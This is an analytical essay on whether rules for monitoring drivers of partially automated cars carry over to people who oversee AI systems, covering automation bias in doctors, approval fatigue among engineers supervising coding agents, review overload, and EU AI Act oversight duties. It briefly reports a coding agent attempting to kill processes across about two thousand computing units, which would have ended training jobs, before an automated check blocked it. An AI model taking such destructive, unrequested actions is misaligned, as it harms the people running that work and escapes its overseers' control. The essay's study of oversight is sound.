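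A direct test of monitoring would compare crashes per mile of automated driving in cars with stricter and laxer monitors. If the stricter monitor cut crashes by 20 percent, a study with the usual statistical standards would need about 640 crashes in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Nissan Rogues with partial automation in Cicchino's study had 69 lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads, and nobody knows how many of those happened while the system was on. The recording requirement in H-26-3 would make a study of this size much easier.

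### Measures that rely less on attention

The NTSB does not expect better monitoring to solve the problem alone, so it recommends both better monitors and restrictions on the automation itself. Most of these restrictions reduce the harm from a driver's lapse in attention even if the monitor misses it.

A carmaker can restrict the automation to roads it has mapped. Interstates have no cross traffic, so if Autopilot had worked only on interstates, it would not have been on when lorries crossed the cars' paths at Williston and Delray Beach. Interstates carried 26 percent of US traffic in 2021 but had 10 percent of crashes. But both Ford crashes happened on interstates where Ford allowed hands-free driving, and a stopped car is as hard to detect there as anywhere. Long, uneventful roads are also where people find it hardest to stay alert. A map helps more if the carmaker updates it with work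 zones like the one in Philadelphia, where the NTSB thought hands-free driving should not have been available.

Compulsory emergency braking has the best crash evidence of any measure here. PARTS found that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49 percent, and fatal or serious ones by 42 percent. Ford's 2022 car let drivers turn it off and keep using BlueCruise, which the NTSB listed as a deficiency. Cicchino and the NTSB both argue for keeping it on because its benefit is established and that of partial automation is not. Requiring it would probably not have prevented the two Ford crashes, but the NTSB notes that a recent federal safety standard covers stationary cars at night and at highway speed, so future cars should do better.

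The automation's top speed could also depend on how far ahead the car can reliably recognise a stopped vehicle. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* only if

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

A car that recognises stopped vehicles 60 metres away, reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second can stop in time only if it is travelling at 24 metres per second (54 mph) or less. At 75 mph it would need to recognise them 110 metres away. The 60-metre figure is invented, but the calculation shows what a carmaker would have to demonstrate before allowing hands-free driving at 75 mph without relying on the driver to spot a stopped car.

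A strict limit would create a hazard by holding a car to 54 mph in 70 mph traffic, and the driver would probably switch the automation off. A looser rule would keep the automation to the posted limit by making a feature like Ford's optional speed limiter compulsory.

Shared steering is meant to make lapses rarer. In some cars, the automation switches off when the driver turns the wheel and has to be reactivated, so drivers learn to leave the wheel alone. With shared or "cooperative" steering, the automation stays on when the driver moves the car slightly within its lane, for example to give a lorry more room. AutoConnectedCar's *Human Drivers in Self-Driving Vehicles Need Nudges* (2024) describes Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise as systems that switch off, and Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as systems with shared steering.

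The evidence for shared steering comes from an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners of cars from these four companies. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners with shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to expect to keep driving hands-free when traffic became unnerving. Most owners believed their car had shared steering, whether or not it did.

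That is a large difference, but it concerns what people say they would do in imagined situations. The comparison is also between two pairs of companies whose customers and advertising differ in other ways. BlueCruise, the system in both Ford crashes, has shared steering, which can help a driver who rests a hand on the wheel but not one whose car lets them keep their hands on a phone instead.

A simpler way to help drivers keep their eyes on the road is to display information closer to their line of sight. Mazdas that project a display onto the windscreen had 3 to 9 percent fewer claims, depending on the type of insurance. HLDI suggests this may be because drivers needed to look down less.

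### The dispute over the remedy

Supporters of better monitoring can point out that drivers are inattentive without automation too. In the IIHS trial, Volvo drivers spent between a tenth and a fifth of their time on other activities when they drove by hand. A distracted driver may leave the lane when steering by hand, whereas the automation keeps the car in it. If so, the best policy is to keep the automation and improve the monitoring. Monitoring also works in manual driving, where most crashes happen, and most Subaru owners in the survey accept it.

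Carmakers have further evidence that the automation is useful. In a field study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control under similar conditions. Tesla reports lower crash rates with Autopilot on than off, although Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found that the gap narrows after adjusting for the share of motorway driving. If these systems prevent crashes, restrictions that lead people to switch them off will cause deaths, though no investigator will be able to tell which crashes the systems would have prevented. The argument is sound, but it depends on a benefit that has not yet appeared in police and insurance data.

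The case for less automation starts with adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver. IIHS found that drivers using it were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when they drove manually, while drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to. Other studies link adaptive cruise control to longer following distances and less tailgating. Lane centring has added little or nothing to crash prevention in the data so far, so removing continuous steering would do little measurable harm to safety and would give the driver back a task that demands attention.

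A milder version of this view is that the steering should be less smooth. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The later software in group C's Volvos may have made those drivers more relaxed, but Reagan and colleagues found that group C differed from the others in more than its software. There is also some evidence against it. In an experiment for AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers had a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the drivers may have been paying more attention, but it could equally mean that supervising the car is tiring.

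Today's automation is already rough in heavy traffic. AAA (2025), the US motoring organisation, drove five cars through such traffic for an average of 342 miles each. Something notable went wrong about every 3.2 miles, or every nine minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85 percent of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. These events give the driver frequent reminders to supervise. The San Antonio driver was on an open road at night, where the automation probably ran smoothly until it reached the Honda. Making it rougher there would mean adding faults on purpose, which no carmaker could defend after a crash. Shared steering is a more sensible way to keep the driver busy.

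Developers of driverless cars go further and conclude that no car should depend on a human watcher. The company that became Waymo once tested a motorway system on Google employees. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said cameras had recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, falling asleep. The company dropped the system and concentrated on cars that need no driver. The argument is strong because the employees knew they were on camera and because more capable systems make the watcher's job harder. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that NHTSA has escalated its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still needs supervision, after a series of crashes.

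Level 3 cars are in between, since the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, initially worked only on motorways and at up to 60 km/h. The speed limit follows the principle of matching speed to the sensors, and the Level 3 arrangement makes clear who is watching the road. But a Level 3 driver is less engaged in driving than a Level 2 driver when asked to take over, so the car must give enough notice and cope safely if the driver doesn't respond.

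It is difficult to determine whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers by comparing their crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federally required crash reports for Level 4 vehicles and police reports for human drivers. They warn that the two sources have different reporting rules, so a minor bump may appear in one and not the other. Waymo's own researchers have published lower rates of injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers in the same cities. However, Waymo's cars operate in chosen areas with professional maintenance, so that record doesn't transfer to a car that a private owner can take anywhere.

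Even if driverless cars are much safer, they don't help people who already own Level 2 cars. Those cars will stay on the road for a decade or more, and software updates can't make most of them driverless. The available remedies are stricter monitoring, emergency braking that stays on, and limits on the speeds and roads where the system can be used, which carmakers could deliver in software updates if the cars have suitable sensors.

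## Judging whether people who oversee AI lapse as drivers do

Crash investigators took ten years to build the case for monitoring drivers, and they built it around cars. People who oversee AI systems have a similar job on paper, but the driving rules are a good model for them only if five premises hold:

1. People who oversee AI lapse in predictable ways.
2. A lapse shows in behaviour that someone can measure.
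3. An attentive overseer would recognise the error.
4. The overseer has time to intervene.
5. Some party controls the equipment, and regulators can make that party monitor the overseer.

If all five hold, regulators have the same reasons to require monitoring as they have with carmakers. For Level 2 driving the five hold fairly well, although some drivers on Victor's test track looked straight at the hazard and still hit it. For AI, whether they hold depends on the job. The overseer might be a doctor who consults a diagnostic aid, an engineer who approves the actions of a coding agent (an AI system that writes software and can run commands on the engineer's computer), or an official who signs decisions that software has prepared, such as refusals of a benefit.

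### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can test whether doctors check an AI's advice by deliberately making some of it wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

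Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. This overlaps with automation complacency, in which people don't check the machine, but people with automation bias may check and still defer to it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after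 statistical adjustment.

The wrong advice clearly did harm, but we can't attribute the whole gap to lapses. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so part of the gap comes from help the other group never got. Even a doctor who rejected all three errors might have scored below a colleague in the comparison group. But only about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did.

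A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose output again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

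So the design of the equipment affects how well people oversee it, as the NTSB argued about cars. But a red light next to a wrong answer also gives the doctor new information about the answer. In a car, the nearest equivalent is a collision warning, which alerts the driver to the hazard and would help even an attentive driver.

All of these doctors worked on test cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real consultations, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot. The researchers tried to tell those doctors' notes from notes written without the chatbot, and did about as well as chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. This is reassuring, but the notes could also be similar because the chatbot wrote roughly what a doctor would have written anyway. The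 comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Engineers who approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This high rate may not mean that users have lapsed. If 1 request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.5 percent and someone who never reads the requests approves 100 percent, so the approval rate alone barely distinguishes them.

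To judge whether an overseer has lapsed, someone has to know that a particular request was bad. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one harmless request changed into a clearly dangerous command, which the environment would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

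The decline resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test, though the article doesn't state whether the timing was random. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. Having none of their own files at risk may have made the testers careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article promotes auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the requests.

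Many users have chosen to stop supervising individual commands. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). These users resemble a driver who picks up a phone because the car has coped so far. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it doesn't show that people have come to trust the agent.

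Experienced users may also supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. An engineer who lets the agent run and stops it when something looks odd may be supervising better than one who clicks "approve" all day. The equivalent in a Level 2 car would be a driver who takes both hands off the wheel but watches the road.

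Self-reports are also mixed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of them may have done so only for requests to read ordinary files, which may be sensible. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing the danger may not have made them more careful, or people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

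### A company whose reviewers fell behind

The most detailed record of overseers at work comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, output per developer had roughly doubled, and reviewing had changed as well.

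| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

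The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have just clicked "approve" on the extra pull requests.

A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to add, so a silent approval isn't necessarily a lapse. Late in the period, the company also decided to let some changes through on an automated review alone, so part of the fall from 89 to 68 percent resulted from that policy. Reviewers were not treating AI's work more leniently. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with AI involvement were about as likely to get a human review as the others and drew about 9 percent more human comments.

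The company's figures showed no sign of damage. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures miss faults that nobody has found yet. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly at one company, which was unusually keen on AI and where developers chose when to adopt it.

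*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports the same conclusion with data from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few very prolific contributors probably explain it. In both studies, the volume of work explains the loss of scrutiny better than misplaced trust in AI does.

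People who oversee AI do therefore lapse, and in some settings they do so regularly enough to plan for. But the lapse at the software company differs from the one in the San Antonio crash. The driver had one road to watch and looked at a screen instead, while the reviewers had three times as many changes arriving and could not have read them all with the same care.

### What shows that a reviewer is paying attention

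Drivers have to look at the road to supervise the car, so looking away is evidence of a lapse. People who review an AI's work, however, mostly lapse while facing the right screen.

The closest thing to a driver monitoring system for this work is a research prototype from the software company JetBrains. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. It could show reviewers which parts they have not yet viewed, catching a skipped section much as a car catches a driver's long look at a phone.

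Monitoring people's gaze would not catch poor judgement. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers scanned the labelled passages as thoroughly as the rest and spent longer looking at them, up to 60 percent longer for complex code. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the label helped reviewers. Gaze is probably still of some use, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults.

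*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen after an overseer, in this case a doctor, has looked at an AI's answer. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an AI aid's answer with the sources it cited, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

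In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the aid's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported the aid, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign this at random, doctors who saw support may have been less sure to begin with. Still, the task required doctors to rate every source, so they could not skip the evidence. A camera would have classed them as attentive in all 15 decisions where they saw support for the aid and gave up a correct answer.

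Signs that are easy to record, such as a click on "approve", are about as informative as torque on a steering wheel. The click shows that someone dealt with the prompt, as the Williston driver dealt with his. Approval time is more useful, but only when it is very short. The median pull request at He's company had 61 lines in April 2026, and nobody reads 61 lines of code in three seconds, so approving a request that size in three seconds is good evidence of a lapse. A three-minute approval proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Similarly, a driver's closed eyes are good evidence of a lapse, but open eyes don't show that the driver is paying attention.

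### Whether an attentive overseer would see the error

The woman in the Chevrolet in San Antonio needed no special knowledge to see that a car had stopped in front of her. Monitoring drivers makes sense largely because most people who look at a hazard like that recognise it. If someone overseeing an AI would miss an error even while paying attention, a warning to pay attention doesn't help.

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case that overseers would often miss an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and argued that they rely on people to tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones. The evidence he cites suggests that people can't, since they defer to wrong recommendations and override correct ones. In his view, human oversight therefore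 adds little protection, yet it makes a doubtful algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor pass responsibility to the person who signed. That person ends up in the "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they had little control over. Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports whatever oversight they plan, and then submit that case to public review. Much of the same criticism applies to the EU's AI Act, which also relies on human oversight.

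Green's argument conflicts with the reasoning behind driver monitoring. The NTSB assumes that the driver could do the job but isn't doing it, whereas Green argues that an overseer may be unable to do it even when trying hard.

We can roughly estimate how often each happens by regrouping Chanda and colleagues' counts according to whether the doctor and the aid were right at the start.

| Doctor's first answer | Aid's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
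|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The aid was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of them, the doctor had also been wrong before seeing the aid's answer, and all 44 final decisions were wrong. Paying more attention to the aid would probably not have helped these doctors, because they had no correct answer to compare it with. In the other 48, the doctor had the correct answer at first, but 17 abandoned it. Even if monitoring had prevented all 17 of those errors, which is unlikely given how closely the doctors had looked, 44 of the 92 decisions would still have been wrong.

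The table also shows that the aid was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, while the doctors who had its help scored 82.6 percent. They did better than they had alone, at 70.8 percent, but the aid would have scored higher with nobody checking it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, also raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes lowers accuracy. Multiple-choice questions favor the aid, however. The questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in its language model's training data, and a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient or order a test.

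There are good objections to Green. The doctors in Chanda's study could sometimes tell good advice from bad. They adopted 64 percent of the correct advice they needed and resisted 65 percent of the wrong advice that could have changed a right answer, whereas someone who deferred blindly would have resisted none of it. The traffic-light trial suggests that better equipment can improve oversight, so failure under one design doesn't prove that people would fail under every design. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Driver monitoring addresses only self-control. A driver can already change the outcome with the brakes and see the relevant facts through the windscreen.

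Whether people see an AI's suggestion before or after forming their own judgement may matter too. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, researchers found that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But Chanda's doctors had all committed to an answer beforehand, and more than a third of those who had a right answer to defend still switched to a wrong one.

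The difficulty of spotting an error depends as much on the work as on the person. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were meant to be obvious, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which an engineer cannot learn from the prompt however carefully they read it. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper analyses. In 80 cases users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. Monitoring the engineer's attention could help only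 with the first kind of lapse.

### Time to step in

The stopped Honda in San Antonio was in view for about 12 seconds, and a driver who takes ten more seconds to think may crash. Overseers of AI usually have longer for each item. A pull request can wait overnight, and an agent that has asked permission to run a command does not run it until it gets an answer.

The shortage becomes clear from the total workload. At He's company, each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer had roughly 3.5 times as many lines to review. If reviewers spent the same number of hours on review, they had less than a third of the earlier time for each line. This estimate is crude because medians don't add up the way totals do. Pull requests with AI involvement also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to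 merging, so changes were piling up.

Permission requests create the same problem on a smaller scale. Two hundred requests a day at 30 seconds each take an hour and forty minutes, and users who face hundreds per session have reason to stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue.

An overseer can react too slowly, as a driver can, if an agent doesn't stop to ask. The most permissive users in the study of Claude Code let it work for more than 40 minutes without stopping. Anthropic describes a session of its own in which the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of its computing system, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated check blocked the command, but if it had run, an engineer watching the screen would have read about it only afterwards.

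How much time is enough therefore depends on whether someone can undo the action. A reviewer who approves a faulty change can often reverse it the next day, so catching the fault late still helps. A driver can't undo a collision, and an engineer can't make a leaked password secret again once someone has copied it. Wu and colleagues collected developers' answers about what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, and more than half were requests for limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing, or a way to reverse its actions.

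Officials also have a queue, and they usually have less control over its length. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a summary of his comments to the Financial Times, Green mentions that people who check an algorithm's work have tight schedules and many cases, and he uses Gmail's spam protection as the example. An official with 60 files in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, even an alert official can check only 21 files properly and must leave the other 39 without a proper check.

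### Who controls the equipment

Ford designed the Mach-E's steering automation, camera, gaze zones and alerts, and chose the roads where hands-free driving would work. The NTSB could therefore address a single company when it wanted better monitoring. Few AI overseers work with equipment that one company controls so completely.

At least three parties control which mode a coding agent runs in. Anthropic sets the default, which from 14 August 2026 is auto mode for new sessions on several of its plans. An employer's administrator can set a different default for the organisation or turn auto mode off. Individual users can switch modes with a keystroke unless an administrator prevents it. A rule that bound only the developer would still affect a great many people, because most users keep the default. The developer also holds usage records that show approval rates. Such a rule would not cover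 a company that builds its own agent from a freely available model.

It also wouldn't limit the workload, just as carmakers don't tell their customers how many miles to drive each day. The chief technology officer at He's company set the target that doubled each reviewer's load, and no setting in a coding agent could have prevented that.

Medicine is more fragmented. If a hospital buys a diagnostic aid and builds it into its records system, the hospital and the supplier can log what doctors accept and how quickly. But the doctors in the 2025 trial consulted ChatGPT, a general chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. A hospital can forbid such use but will struggle to monitor it.

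An employer can also discipline or dismiss the people it monitors, which Ford cannot do to drivers. Overseers who expect that may learn to look busy, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. They may also reject sound outputs to show that they are checking. After an accident, an employer could use a log of careless approvals to blame the overseer, and would have most reason to do so if its own targets had made careful approval impossible.

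### The doctor, the engineer and the official

The premises hold to different degrees in the three jobs.

| Premise | Doctor with a diagnostic aid | Engineer approving an agent's actions | Official signing automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses are predictable | Yes for deference, in test cases | Yes, though the best figures come from a vendor | Probably, but with less direct evidence |
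| Behaviour reveals them | Poorly | Partly, through very fast approvals | Partly, through very fast signatures |
| An attentive person would see the error | About half the time in one study | Often for an obvious command, rarely for a hidden effect | For factual mistakes, seldom for predictions |
| There is time to intervene | Usually | Yes if the agent waits, no if it acts alone | Only if the caseload allows it |
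| One party can monitor | Only if the hospital supplies the aid | Developer and employer share control | Yes, the agency |

The engineer's job is the closest to a driver's. Requests are frequent, most are harmless, and in the tester experiment people failed often, and more so with time on the job. Monitoring might well help, but the same experiment suggests that an engineer's attention is least useful on the dangerous commands that software misses, where it is needed most. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and would have let 116 through. Testers had refused 137 of the 937, or 15 percent, and 6 of the 116, or 5 percent. These numbers are small, so the difference may not hold up. A Level 2 driver has an advantage here, because a person can easily see a stopped car that a radar misreads.

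Paying attention protects doctors less than it protects drivers, because doctors lapse by deferring to the AI, often after they have read the material. A camera or a timer therefore has little to detect. In Chanda's study, errors were most dangerous when a source seemed to support them. Checking whether the sources really support the answer would help these doctors more than checking whether they had looked.

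Whether an official lapses as a driver does depends on what kind of error the software makes. If it has misread an applicant's income, an attentive official with the file open can notice, so signing without reading is a lapse much like a driver's. If it has predicted that the applicant is likely to commit fraud, the file may contain nothing to check the prediction against, in which case reading it more carefully won't help. The agency is otherwise a good candidate for regulation, since it owns the computers, keeps the records and answers to the law. It also sets the caseload, so if it monitored officials' attention without counting their files, it would be measuring the effect of the caseload it had set.

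## Writing an attention requirement for people who oversee AI

Every new car sold in the European Union must now have an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), a device that detects when the driver has looked away for too long. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. But it doesn't require an equivalent warning device for the overseers.

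### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, covers providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must also enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

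A provider could arguably meet that last duty with a paragraph in the manual. Carmakers already tell drivers to watch the road, but the NTSB concluded that such instructions have limited effect. An official who understands automation bias can also fail to notice it in their own work at the end of a long afternoon.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the AI system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These monitoring duties concern the system, not the person overseeing it. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which presumably includes deciding how many files an official must process in a day.

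| | ADDW rule for cars | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Fit a device that warns a distracted driver | Enable overseers to stay aware of over-reliance; give them training, authority and support |
| Threshold | 3.5 or 6 seconds, depending on speed | None |
| Test | A test driver looks away and the car must warn | None specified |
| Evidence across people | The carmaker must show that it works for a range of drivers | None specified |
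| Applies from | July 2024 for new types, July 2026 for all new vehicles | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The dates in the last row are new because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

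Article 14 clearly covers an official who signs benefit refusals that software has prepared, and it covers many doctors who use diagnostic aids sold as medical devices. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who approves an ordinary coding agent's commands, because software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Of the three jobs, the engineer's is the most like a driver's, so the Act probably leaves out the overseer the car rules fit best.

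### What the draft standards add

A standard can turn a vague legal duty into a test. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow an approved standard can benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume they comply with the duties the standard covers.

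The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026, and public comment closes on 7 October. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on reaction time, overload and "Testing for automation bias". The testing clause is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring anyone to measure overseers, but all the draft's clauses on automation bias fit on one page.

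The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, the British standards body. A provider can test a design on volunteers before selling it, much as a carmaker runs a crash test. But the provider usually has no part in the deployer's daily work, so it won't know when a particular official has stopped reading the files.

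In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. A deployer would use it before launch, and later for training, to see whether overseers notice the errors. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and give the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because it could cause a real error if used in practice.

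### Checklists and tests

An auditor could check compliance with Article 14 using a checklist that covers whether overseers have received information about automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this with an empirical test, in which researchers watch overseers at work and record whether they catch errors. A checklist takes few resources, but a system may pass it even if nobody effectively oversees the system. An empirical test shows whether oversight works, but it needs skilled researchers, its results may not transfer to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer.

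The car rules make a similar compromise, relying on a dossier from the carmaker and a few spot checks. The European Commission also lets testers repeat an ADDW test with a variation in the test driver's behaviour, because any system that interprets human behaviour will sometimes get it wrong. A test of overseers needs to allow a similar repeat before anyone acts on a single bad result.

Several proposals from 2026 would measure overseers continually, not just in a one-off test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they spend on each item, how often they overrule the AI or refer a case upwards, and how many seeded errors (known mistakes placed among their real cases) they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)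 proposes re-examining a sample of the cases in which the overseer agreed with the AI.

### Choosing the sign

An employer has no sign of an AI reviewer's attention that is as reliable as a driver's gaze, so it has to choose among several weak signs and one that is slow.

Time spent on an item is easy to record but can mislead. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Their reviews also came to take 3.5 times as long, apparently because the code waited longer in a queue. A monitor that relied on elapsed time would have rated these reviewers as increasingly careful. The agents' code may also have improved, but the change tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approval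 rates for code written by people fell in the same projects.

Very short review times are more useful. A 300-word case summary takes more than a minute to read at normal speed, so an official who signs it after five seconds has not read it. Software can detect this immediately and prompt the official to look again.

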